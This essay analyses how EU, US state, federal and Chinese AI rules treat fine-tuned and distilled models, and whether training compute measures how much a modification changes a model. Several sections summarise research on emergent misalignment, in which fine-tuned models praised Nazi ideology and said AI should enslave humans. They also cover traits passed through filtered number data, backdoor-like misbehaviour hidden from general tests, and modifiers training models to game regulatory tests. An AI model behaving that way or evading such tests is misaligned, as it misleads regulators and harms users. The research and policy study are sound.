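New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original definitions, which included a clause on distilled models, with California's. The software firm is therefore probably outside the Act for the same reason as in California.

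In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine lists companies that fall outside the definition because they only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. The list does not mention fine-tuning. On this reading, a firm that only calls a model through an API falls outside the definition, but one that changes the weights still has to rely on the wording about compute.

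Several provisions in New York bear on modifiers:

- A "person" includes a group acting in concert. Three firms that plan a training project together could therefore be one frontier developer, while three unconnected firms could not.
- The Act exempts accredited New York universities when they are doing academic research on AI models.
- A large frontier developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. This leaves the original developer free to blame a modifier, without establishing that the modifier is liable.
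- The Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the Act, so New York could clarify the treatment of fine-tuning without new legislation.

New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for failing to file applies to "any person", but only large frontier developers have to file, so the software firm should not face it. Only large developers face penalties for violating the main safety duties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

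The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) looks almost identical to California's law, but it defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. It omits California's words about how much compute the person "has used." Because the specifications include the original training run, a regulator in Illinois has a better argument that the original developer's compute counts as the software firm's.

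That was probably not the aim. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions closely track those of the other two states, and a court might prefer to keep the three laws consistent. But a careful firm would have more reason to publish a transparency report in Illinois, especially since the report is short.

Illinois mainly adds an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and reporting requirements. The auditor would therefore check whether the developer had followed its own definition of a substantial modification, but the Act does not expressly require the auditor to decide whether that definition was sensible.

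### Federal bills that make release conditional

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use.

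The software firm would have much more reason for concern under this bill. It starts with a system already over the threshold, so the amount of compute it adds doesn't matter. The firm could be covered if training on contracts counts as a substantial modification, a term the bill does not define. Even if it doesn't count, the word "owns" could cover the firm if owning a modified copy means owning the system. The bill also has no revenue threshold.

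A covered firm would have to take part in the testing programme and supply materials on request, which could include the weights, code and training data. The software firm has the weights and its contracts, but not the 20 trillion tokens used to train the original model. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. The fine for doing so is at least $1 million a day, and 20 days at that minimum would equal the firm's annual revenue.

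Reason (2025) quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill makes release depend on participating and supplying information, but no provision requires a system to pass the tests, so the text stops somewhat short of a veto. In practice, the department could still delay a release if it worked slowly or kept asking for more material. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill as a foundation for preventing catastrophic risks and identifies only a handful of small issues.

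The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

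Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not address whether a fine-tuned copy of an approved model would need its own approval. Its definition of superintelligence, however, covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. If a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could give an open-weight model such capabilities, the original model would be banned, and its developer would be breaking the law before anyone had done the fine-tuning.

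Such a rule addresses the fact that nobody can recall published weights. But what counts as "easily" changes as training methods improve, so a lawful model could become unlawful without any change to its weights. Penalties that include up to 20 years in prison make that uncertainty more serious. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

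Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act addresses modification more directly. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" as separate defined terms. Having two terms would let lawmakers attach different duties to different sizes of change, which the state laws do not clearly do.

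### China: filing the service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through an API. A provider must complete a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase that in practice covers most public chatbots. These duties don't depend on the provider's revenue or the compute used for its model.

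The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, distinguishes between filing and a lighter process called registration. Filing is much like approval because officials review the service's safety before accepting it. An application can instead register with a local office if it directly calls the capabilities of an already filed model, through an API or by other means. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services, and local offices had registered 105 applications.

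If the software firm sent its customers' questions to the developer's filed model and changed only the system prompt, it could probably use registration. If it fine-tuned the model, its service would run on a model that nobody has filed. The regulator's notices on registration do not specifically mention fine-tuning, but the word "directly" suggests that the firm would need its own filing. There is no minimum amount of training, so an adapter trained on a few thousand contracts could trigger the same requirement as training on a trillion tokens. Running an unmodified copy on the firm's own servers is harder to classify, because the phrase "other means" might cover it.

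A new filing would at least mean that the modified model is tested. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document on how to assess these services, requires testers to sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. These tests could detect whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. But the document's 31 listed risks mostly concern prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights, so a modified model could pass even if it were better than the original at helping with a cyberattack.

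TC260-003 also required firms that build on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. That would have prevented the software firm from basing a public service on an unfiled American model, even if its own version passed every test. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025, and it is less clear that this condition still applies.

The Measures exempt a firm that uses its fine-tuned model only internally. They also do not clearly cover someone who publishes modified weights without running a service, although a company that later offers the model to the public would have a provider's duties. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can suspend its service.

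### The software firm's position under each rule

The table assumes that the firm offers its contract model to the public and has never trained a frontier model of its own.

| Rule | Trigger | Who is responsible for the contract model | Consequence for the software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million | The original developer, apart from the flaw in the wording | None of the developer's duties |
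| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model and personally using more than 10^26 operations | Probably nobody; the original developer remains responsible for its own model | Probably none; at most a short report, incident reporting and whistleblower rules, with no civil penalty for failing to report |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Probably none; state rules could clarify this |
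| Illinois SB 315 | Training a frontier model with computing power that meets the 10^26 threshold | Less clear, because the definition omits what the person "has used" | Possibly a short report and incident reporting |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Owning or substantially modifying a system above 10^26 operations | The software firm, if its change is substantial or it "owns" the system | Federal testing before release; at least $1 million a day for violations |
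| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developing or deploying an advanced system; ban if it is, or could easily become, superintelligent | The sponsors' summary has no separate rule for derivatives | A pause, then possibly federal approval |
| China's generative AI rules | Offering the public a service that can influence opinion | The software firm, as provider of the service | Probably a full filing, because it no longer directly calls a filed model |

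## Does training compute show how much a modification changes a model?

The European Commission's one-third test and California's vetoed SB 1047 both use training compute to decide when a fine-tuned model counts as new. Compute has practical advantages. A firm knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to book and pay for the chips. An auditor can check the figure against cloud bills without running the model. Two engineers who calculate the compute used in the same training run will usually get similar totals, but they could argue about whether the model has become "significantly" more capable.

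Hacker and Holweg call compute thresholds crude but defend them for now. They argue that the alternatives, including the number of weights and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), are crude too, and that a clear cutoff at least lets a firm work out whether the rules cover it.

But several recent modifications suggest that compute is a weak guide to how much a model has changed.

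### DeepSeek-R1: a large change for 5 per cent of the compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, a month later. Both started from V3-Base, the result of a long pre-training run.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes how reinforcement learning produced the new abilities. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and software checked them, but nobody showed the model how to reason. An experimental version called R1-Zero had only this training on top of V3-Base. It improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students. R1 itself combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, partly to make its answers easier to read.

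The R1 project took 147,000 chip hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model. DeepSeek first published this figure in a peer-reviewed *Nature* article, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2,788,000 hours on the same type of chip, so the R1 project used 5.3 per cent as many. Without R1-Zero, which was a separate model, the share is under 2 per cent.

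Reinforcement learning's share is probably even smaller when measured in operations, the unit the legal thresholds use. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step. If every answer had reached the maximum permitted length, generating and training on them would have taken about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.9 per cent of the pre-training compute. Chips do far fewer operations per hour when generating text than during pre-training, so counting chip hours makes reinforcement learning's share look larger.

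DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 on the same benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
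| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The change was large in mathematics and programming contests, small in general knowledge and slightly negative in following instructions. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the olympiad result, because the training data for V3-Base ended before that competition. The table may understate the effect of the modification, because V3 had some further training after V3-Base that included reasoning examples from an R1-series model.

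DeepSeek warns that people can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable.

If another firm had downloaded V3-Base and made the reasoning model R1 from it, the firm would have used about 5 per cent of the original compute. That is below the one-third indicator, so the firm would not have become a provider. DeepSeek's documentation would have described V3, and nobody would have had to document R1. The cost, about $294,000, was also far below the $10 million threshold in SB 1047.

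The Commission could still have relied on its underlying legal test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities. Doubling a score on a difficult mathematics competition seems to qualify. But V3's training compute is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, so the firm would have had only the ordinary duties. Nobody would have had to assess R1's systemic risks unless the Commission had designated it a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

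### The same result can take very different amounts of compute

Developers can also reach similar results with very different budgets. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a method for training research agents, which are models that search for sources and write reports. An agent trained this way for about $1,700 performed competitively with DR Tulu, an earlier agent whose training cost more than $30,000. The newer method scores each practice answer against more detailed criteria, so the model learns more from each answer and needs 140 training steps instead of 1,900. A compute threshold set between the two budgets would cover only the more expensive modification, even though both have similar effects.

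The same problem affects models trained from scratch. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip hours on slightly better hardware and performed no better. The paper acknowledges that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. If they are roughly right, a firm could use three times as much compute to modify Llama as it took to train V3 in full and still not reach the one-third threshold.

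Better methods also make the threshold less effective over time, because they reduce the compute needed for a given improvement to an existing model while the model's original training compute stays the same. A modification that needed a third of the original compute in one year might need a tenth two years later.

### Emergent misalignment: the same compute, different behaviour

A model's behaviour can also get worse without any gain in capability. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each task paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

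The model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. But it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazi ideology, asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people with everyday problems. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate rose to about 50 per cent when the researchers used the newer GPT-4.1.

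Training on this dataset took very little compute. If each example had 500 tokens, the dataset had 3 million tokens, and one pass through it would take a five-millionth of the compute used to pre-train a model on 15 trillion tokens.

The control experiments are even stronger evidence against relying on compute. Betley and colleagues trained other models in a very similar way on secure code, and these did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Training compute would not have distinguished these models from the misaligned ones, and in the second case even the code was identical. Betley and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the intent the examples seem to show, and that a model that learns to slip flaws into a user's code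 without warning may generalise to harming users in other ways.

Other researchers have found the same effect with different data. According to Betley and colleagues, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. In a 2026 replication, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the rate for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a case where nine of the smallest possible adapters were enough to misalign a model with 14 billion weights. An adapter of that kind would hold only 16,384 numbers for the matrix of 67 million in the earlier example.

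The researchers chose the questions, so these rates do not measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and the effect nearly disappeared in weaker models. The experiments are good evidence that a small modification can change a model's general behavior, but not that it can make a model better at building weapons. Small fine-tunes can also remove a model's safeguards, a risk DeepSeek acknowledges for R1.

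### Large training runs that change little

A modifier can also use a lot of compute without changing much that a safety regulator cares about, usually to teach the model a language or a body of text.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip hours used to build a model for Indian languages. The main stage of continued pre-training covered 974 billion tokens and took about 25,100 hours. Reinforcement learning for the released model took only 763 hours, or 1.4 per cent of the listed total. If the starting model had been trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, the main stage alone would have used 39 per cent as much compute as the original training, enough to make the modifier a provider in the EU. Reinforcement learning would barely have added to that figure, although R1 shows that it can greatly improve reasoning.

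Teaching a model a language can create risks, because the model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that its safety training did not cover. Still, improving a model's Tamil does not obviously make it more dangerous than improving its reasoning does, and the one-third test would give new duties to the modifier who added the Tamil.

The copyright and training-summary duties would make sense anyway, because compute is a fairly good guide to how much text a modifier used when it trains on raw documents. Compute is much less useful for deciding who should test a model for dangerous capabilities.

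### Comparing what the two models can do

A more direct approach would be to test the original and modified models and measure the difference. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, but four outside experts wrote it and it does not represent the Commission's position.

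Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest treating the size of the change in behaviour as one relevant factor. They also think the assessment should not depend on who made the change or how it came about. The Commission, by contrast, never applies its one-third test to the original provider.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers give each model questions of increasing difficulty and estimate the level it can reach in each of four broad cognitive domains. They then add up the differences between the two profiles:

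distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count as positive numbers. In the following invented example, a regulator treats a model as new if the distance is greater than 1.0.

| Model | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
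| Fine-tuned on contracts | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Trained to reason, like R1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

The reasoning model counts as new and the contract model does not, regardless of how much compute their training took. The regulator would thus avoid two of the mistakes that a compute threshold can cause.

The distance also shows how small changes accumulate. Suppose three unconnected firms modify a model in turn, and each raises a different capability by 0.4. Each firm has moved the model only 0.4 from the version it received, but the final model is 1.2 from the original and counts as new. The largest difference in any one capability is only 0.4, which is partly why Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer adding up the differences to using only the largest one. The regulator would still have to decide whether the third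 firm should answer for the first two firms' changes.

The last row of the table shows a serious weakness in the profile. The model trained on insecure code might give harmful answers a fifth of the time on some questions, but its profile barely changes because it can solve almost the same problems as before. A model with its safeguards removed could have exactly the same profile as the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities (what it tends to do) can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work, though propensities may matter more to a safety regulator than capabilities.

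### Comparing answers one by one

The study's second method compares how the two models answer individual multiple-choice questions. Two models can both get 80 per cent right while making completely different mistakes. The method uses a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

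A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show.

Suppose an original model and a modified one each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would choose the right answer 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so their expected agreement is about 65.3 per cent. If they give the same answer to 90 questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. If they give the same answer to only 68, it is about 0.08. In both cases the modified model is as accurate as the original, so its capability profile might not change at all.

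The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. This captures more information, but an exact copy of a model can score 0 against the original. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent to the right answer and 10 per cent to each of the three wrong ones on every question. If testers compare it with an exact copy, observed agreement is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A regulator that treated every model with a low score as new would count this copy as a new model. To avoid this, it would need to compare the modified model's score against the original with the original's score against itself.

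CAPA also depends heavily on the choice of questions. This can help a regulator with one concern, such as biology, because a small test on that subject is enough to look for changes there. But covering everything a general-purpose model does would require an impractically large collection of tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore prefer capability profiles for general-purpose models, especially since they have proposed using the same profiles to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A regulator could then use one set of tests for both decisions.

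### Predicting the change without testing every model

Testing every fine-tuned model would be a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider estimating the change from facts about the modification, such as its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and how far it moved the weights. Compute is one of several possible proxies, and it doesn't suit every modification. Rounding a model's weights, for example, uses no training data and almost no compute, so they would instead measure how much precision the model lost.

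Before relying on any proxy, a regulator would need to find out whether it works. The study proposes the following experiment for each common type of modification:

1. Choose the facts that describe the modification, such as the number of training tokens.
2. Apply the modification to several models at different strengths.
3. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
4. Check whether the facts predict the movement.
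5. If they do, set a threshold on the proxy that corresponds to the chosen threshold on behaviour.

To study rounding, for example, researchers could store the weights of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and test every version. The study lists GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B as possible subjects. These models are small and old by current standards, and a threshold that worked for them might not work for the largest models. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is much stronger in more capable models, which is a reason to expect differences between small and large models.

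Pacchiardi and colleagues list other difficulties. Some training methods achieve more than others with the same compute, so a single figure for "fine-tuning" would be misleading. Adding a skill to a model is also much harder than removing one. The same amount of compute might therefore do little to improve a model's chemistry skills but be more than enough to remove them.

Facts about the training data can also be misleading. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. The quantity and variety of that data would have given a regulator no reason for concern.

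The study sets no numerical threshold for any of its methods. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider choosing one a policy decision and say a regulator would benefit from knowing how many existing models each possible threshold would classify as new. The threshold must at least be high enough that random variation alone doesn't exceed it, since the same model can give different answers to the same question.

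### Combining compute with a check for new risks

Hacker and Holweg also consider whether to presume that every fine-tuned model is substantially modified unless thorough tests show otherwise. They think this would be too burdensome for many small firms, but they reject using compute as the only criterion, partly because of emergent misalignment.

Their compromise adds a "consequence scan" to the compute threshold. The modifier lists the ways its changes could cause harm and considers how severe each harm would be, how often it might happen and how easily someone would notice it, as engineers do when they analyse how a machine might fail. If the scan finds a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider, however little compute it used. A modifier that used more than a third of the original compute becomes a provider unless there is extensive evidence that the change was insignificant. The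 extra duties for systemic-risk models would apply only if the modification affected a systemic risk.

A model fine-tuned on news reports that include allegations against named people might learn to accuse an innocent person of a crime. The training run could be very small, but a scan of the training data alone should detect this danger. A scan of machine manuals would normally find much less risk.

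Hacker and Holweg would also have the original developer test the base model under general conditions with standard benchmarks, and have the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. They recommend simpler procedures for small firms and a public database of models and modifications.

The division is efficient, because the modifier knows its customers and the developer knows the base model. But it could miss emergent misalignment. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own old code, including old security flaws, would probably predict insecure code in its scan. It would be unlikely to predict praise for Nazi ideology, which surprised even the researchers who discovered the effect. If the firm then tested only the model's programming, it would find the insecure code but miss the praise for Nazi ideology. The developer's general tests would not help, because the developer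 ran them on the original model. The modifier would need to repeat at least some of those tests on its own version, which would be easier if the developer published them in a form that others could run.

### Who should have the duty

A measure of change does not settle who should act on it. Williams and colleagues compare three possible policies.

A government could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Someone would then have a duty to examine the model that people use. But the government would need criteria to select the few modifiers who might raise risk to an unacceptable level, and R1 and emergent misalignment both suggest that a compute threshold would select the wrong ones.

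A government could instead require original developers to reduce the risks of modification by adding safeguards or limiting what customers can change. It would deal with a few well-resourced companies and would not have to decide when a derivative becomes a new model. However, a regulator might have no power to intervene if the safeguards failed, and a cautious developer might forbid useful changes. This option is far more practical for a closed model than for one whose weights anyone can download.

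The remaining option is to create no new duties for modifiers and instead issue voluntary guidance or clarify when modifiers are liable for harm. This would keep regulation narrow, but liability mainly works after an injury, and a small firm could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers, and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They say governments should then monitor modifiers and be ready to impose targeted duties. This order is reasonable when nobody has a good test for identifying dangerous modifications. But some modifiers will have no specific duties while governments gather evidence, even if a modification that used little compute has already made a model more dangerous.

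### The drawbacks of behavioural tests

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that testing behaviour is expensive, easy to manipulate and too late.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that measuring a significant change in behaviour may be "moderately burdensome" unless someone establishes good proxies. The cost would matter little to a company that spends millions on training, but someone who fine-tunes a model for a few dollars could easily spend more on the tests than on the training. The cost would fall if a regulator supplied free software for a short standard test, with a full assessment required only when the results looked suspicious.

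Manipulation is harder to prevent. A modifier that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them as the original did. To evade a compute threshold, it would have to hide its chips and computing bills. Keeping the questions secret would help, but then modifiers could not run the official test themselves, and a regulator would have to test a very large number of models.

Tests can also miss problems when nobody is cheating. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that are misaligned only when a prompt contains certain words or resembles their training data. Later training on harmless data hid the problem from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts like those in the original training. A firm could therefore fine-tune a model, notice bad behaviour, train it further and honestly report that it had passed general tests. Betley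 and colleagues also found more misaligned answers when they formatted questions much like the training examples. Tests would be more reliable if modifiers had to disclose their training data, so that testers could write similar prompts.

The objection about timing is strongest for duties that a firm must plan for before training. If the firm learns only from a test after training that it has become a provider, it may not have kept the records it needs to summarise its training content, and it may already have used data that a copyright policy would have excluded. A compute threshold gives the firm a chance to prepare.

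The objection is much weaker for safety. A firm cannot measure what a modified model does until the model exists, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning will change behaviour. But the firm can still test the model before release, and retrain or abandon it if the test reveals a serious problem. For R1, the developer would have risked $294,000 of computing time.

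## Is a distilled model a new model, and who answers for it?

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so a regulator at least knows which two models to compare. Distillation can produce a model that behaves much like an approved one but contains none of its weights. The phone maker in the opening example made its small model by distillation.

### Learning from probabilities and from written answers

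Before a language model writes a token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the older form of distillation uses these probabilities. Suppose a contract so far reads "either party may terminate on thirty days'", and the teacher gives 60 per cent to "notice", 30 per cent to "written" and 10 per cent to "prior". Ordinary training text would show the student only the word that came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show that "written" would have been a sensible choice.

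The training software runs both models on the same text, compares their probabilities at each position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer. A common measure of the difference is:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × natural logarithm of student's probability)

If the student gives the three words 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the loss is about 0.99. The lowest possible loss is about 0.90, which the student reaches only by giving the same probabilities as the teacher.

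This method needs the teacher's probabilities and is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can calculate the probabilities, but a customer of a closed model usually receives only text.

Text is enough for the other method, in which the student learns from written answers:

1. The phone maker collects questions about contracts.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any written reasoning.
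3. It throws away answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as if they were ordinary text.

A distilled model, or student, can differ from its teacher in size, architecture and vocabulary. If a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, as Sun and colleagues propose, the student is a different model. That doesn't settle whether different legal duties should apply to it.

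### DeepSeek's six students

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models alongside R1 by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on written answers. The training took two to three passes over about 800,000 samples. Four of the models started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models, so none of them inherited weights from R1. DeepSeek did not train the six models with reinforcement learning.

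| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
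| R1 itself | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 14-billion-weight student scored 30 points higher on AIME than DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights. *AraReasoner* (2025), a study of reasoning models in Arabic, notes that the 32-billion-weight student reportedly outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

Distillation also worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek trained this way scored 47 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled student of the same size. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports this advantage.

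Training the students took very little compute. If each of the 800,000 samples had 5,000 tokens, they contained 4 billion tokens in total, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once took about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Commission's threshold is a third of the starting model's training compute. If Alibaba trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1,500 times the compute for one pass over the samples. It is still 500 to 750 times the compute for two or three passes.

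Under EU law, DeepSeek is a downstream modifier of Qwen2.5, even though it also made the teacher. As in the R1 example, the one-third indicator and the underlying legal test may give different answers, and if the indicator prevails, nobody has to document the student. In either case, any provider duties for these models would not apply until August 2027, because DeepSeek released them in January 2025.

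Other groups soon did the same without DeepSeek's involvement. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys projects that built datasets of mathematics and programming problems with R1's written reasoning and trained small models on them. Once someone publishes such a dataset, a developer can train a student model without accessing the teacher model.

### What the EU counts

Law firms disagree with the Commission's text on whether a distilled model's training compute includes that of the original model. Technology's Legal Edge states that anyone who distils or quantises a model above 10^23 FLOP must count the compute used to create the original, and that the smaller version will therefore still be a general-purpose model.

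This is wrong for distillation. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission lets providers exclude compute "used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" from the cumulative total. The law firm's claim is better supported for quantisation, because a quantised model inherits the original's weights, and the compute used to train those weights counts towards the total.

A student can also inherit weights from its teacher. A developer might delete half of a teacher's layers, use the remaining layers as the student, and then train it on the full teacher's answers. The better reading is that the teacher's training compute counts in this case, because the teacher supplied the starting weights and the exclusion covers only its role as a teacher.

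The table uses the annex's two definitions of training compute. The broad count is used to determine systemic-risk status. The narrow count covers compute that directly updates the weights and is used for other general-purpose models.

| Compute used for | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | No | No |
| Having the teacher write answers that stay private, including discarded ones | Yes | Probably not |
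| Having the teacher write answers that anyone can access | No | No |
| Training the weights that the student started from | Yes | Unclear |
| Training the student on the answers | Yes | Yes |

The Commission excludes publicly accessible answers from the compute total because they may be indistinguishable from other public data. Oddly, this means a developer just above 10^25 FLOP could reduce its total by publishing the answers its teacher model generated.

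In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office had not yet excluded the compute used to train the teacher model. It expected a provider to estimate the compute used to generate synthetic data, even when another company's model had written the data and the provider did not know how many answers that company had discarded.

The Commission does not explain why it added the exclusion, but comparing two of DeepSeek's student models suggests a good reason. If Alibaba trained both starting models on 18 trillion tokens, the one with 32 billion parameters took about 21 times as much compute as the one with 1.5 billion. Adding the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into R1 to both totals would reduce the ratio to about two, although the larger student scored 73 per cent on AIME and the smaller one 29 per cent. Counting the teacher's compute would have made total compute an even worse guide to each student's capabilities.

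The exclusion also creates a gap. Suppose a firm starts from an open-weight model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further on answers from a frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The open-weight model's total training compute barely changes, so the AI Act does not presume systemic risk.

As a fallback, the Act treats any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models as a systemic-risk model, regardless of its compute, and the Commission can also designate a model as one. But according to the guidelines' footnotes, only compute thresholds currently trigger the duty to notify the Commission. A firm with an unusually capable distilled model could therefore have all the safety duties for systemic-risk models without having to tell the Commission about the model. The Commission would have to find it on its own or be alerted by its scientific panel.

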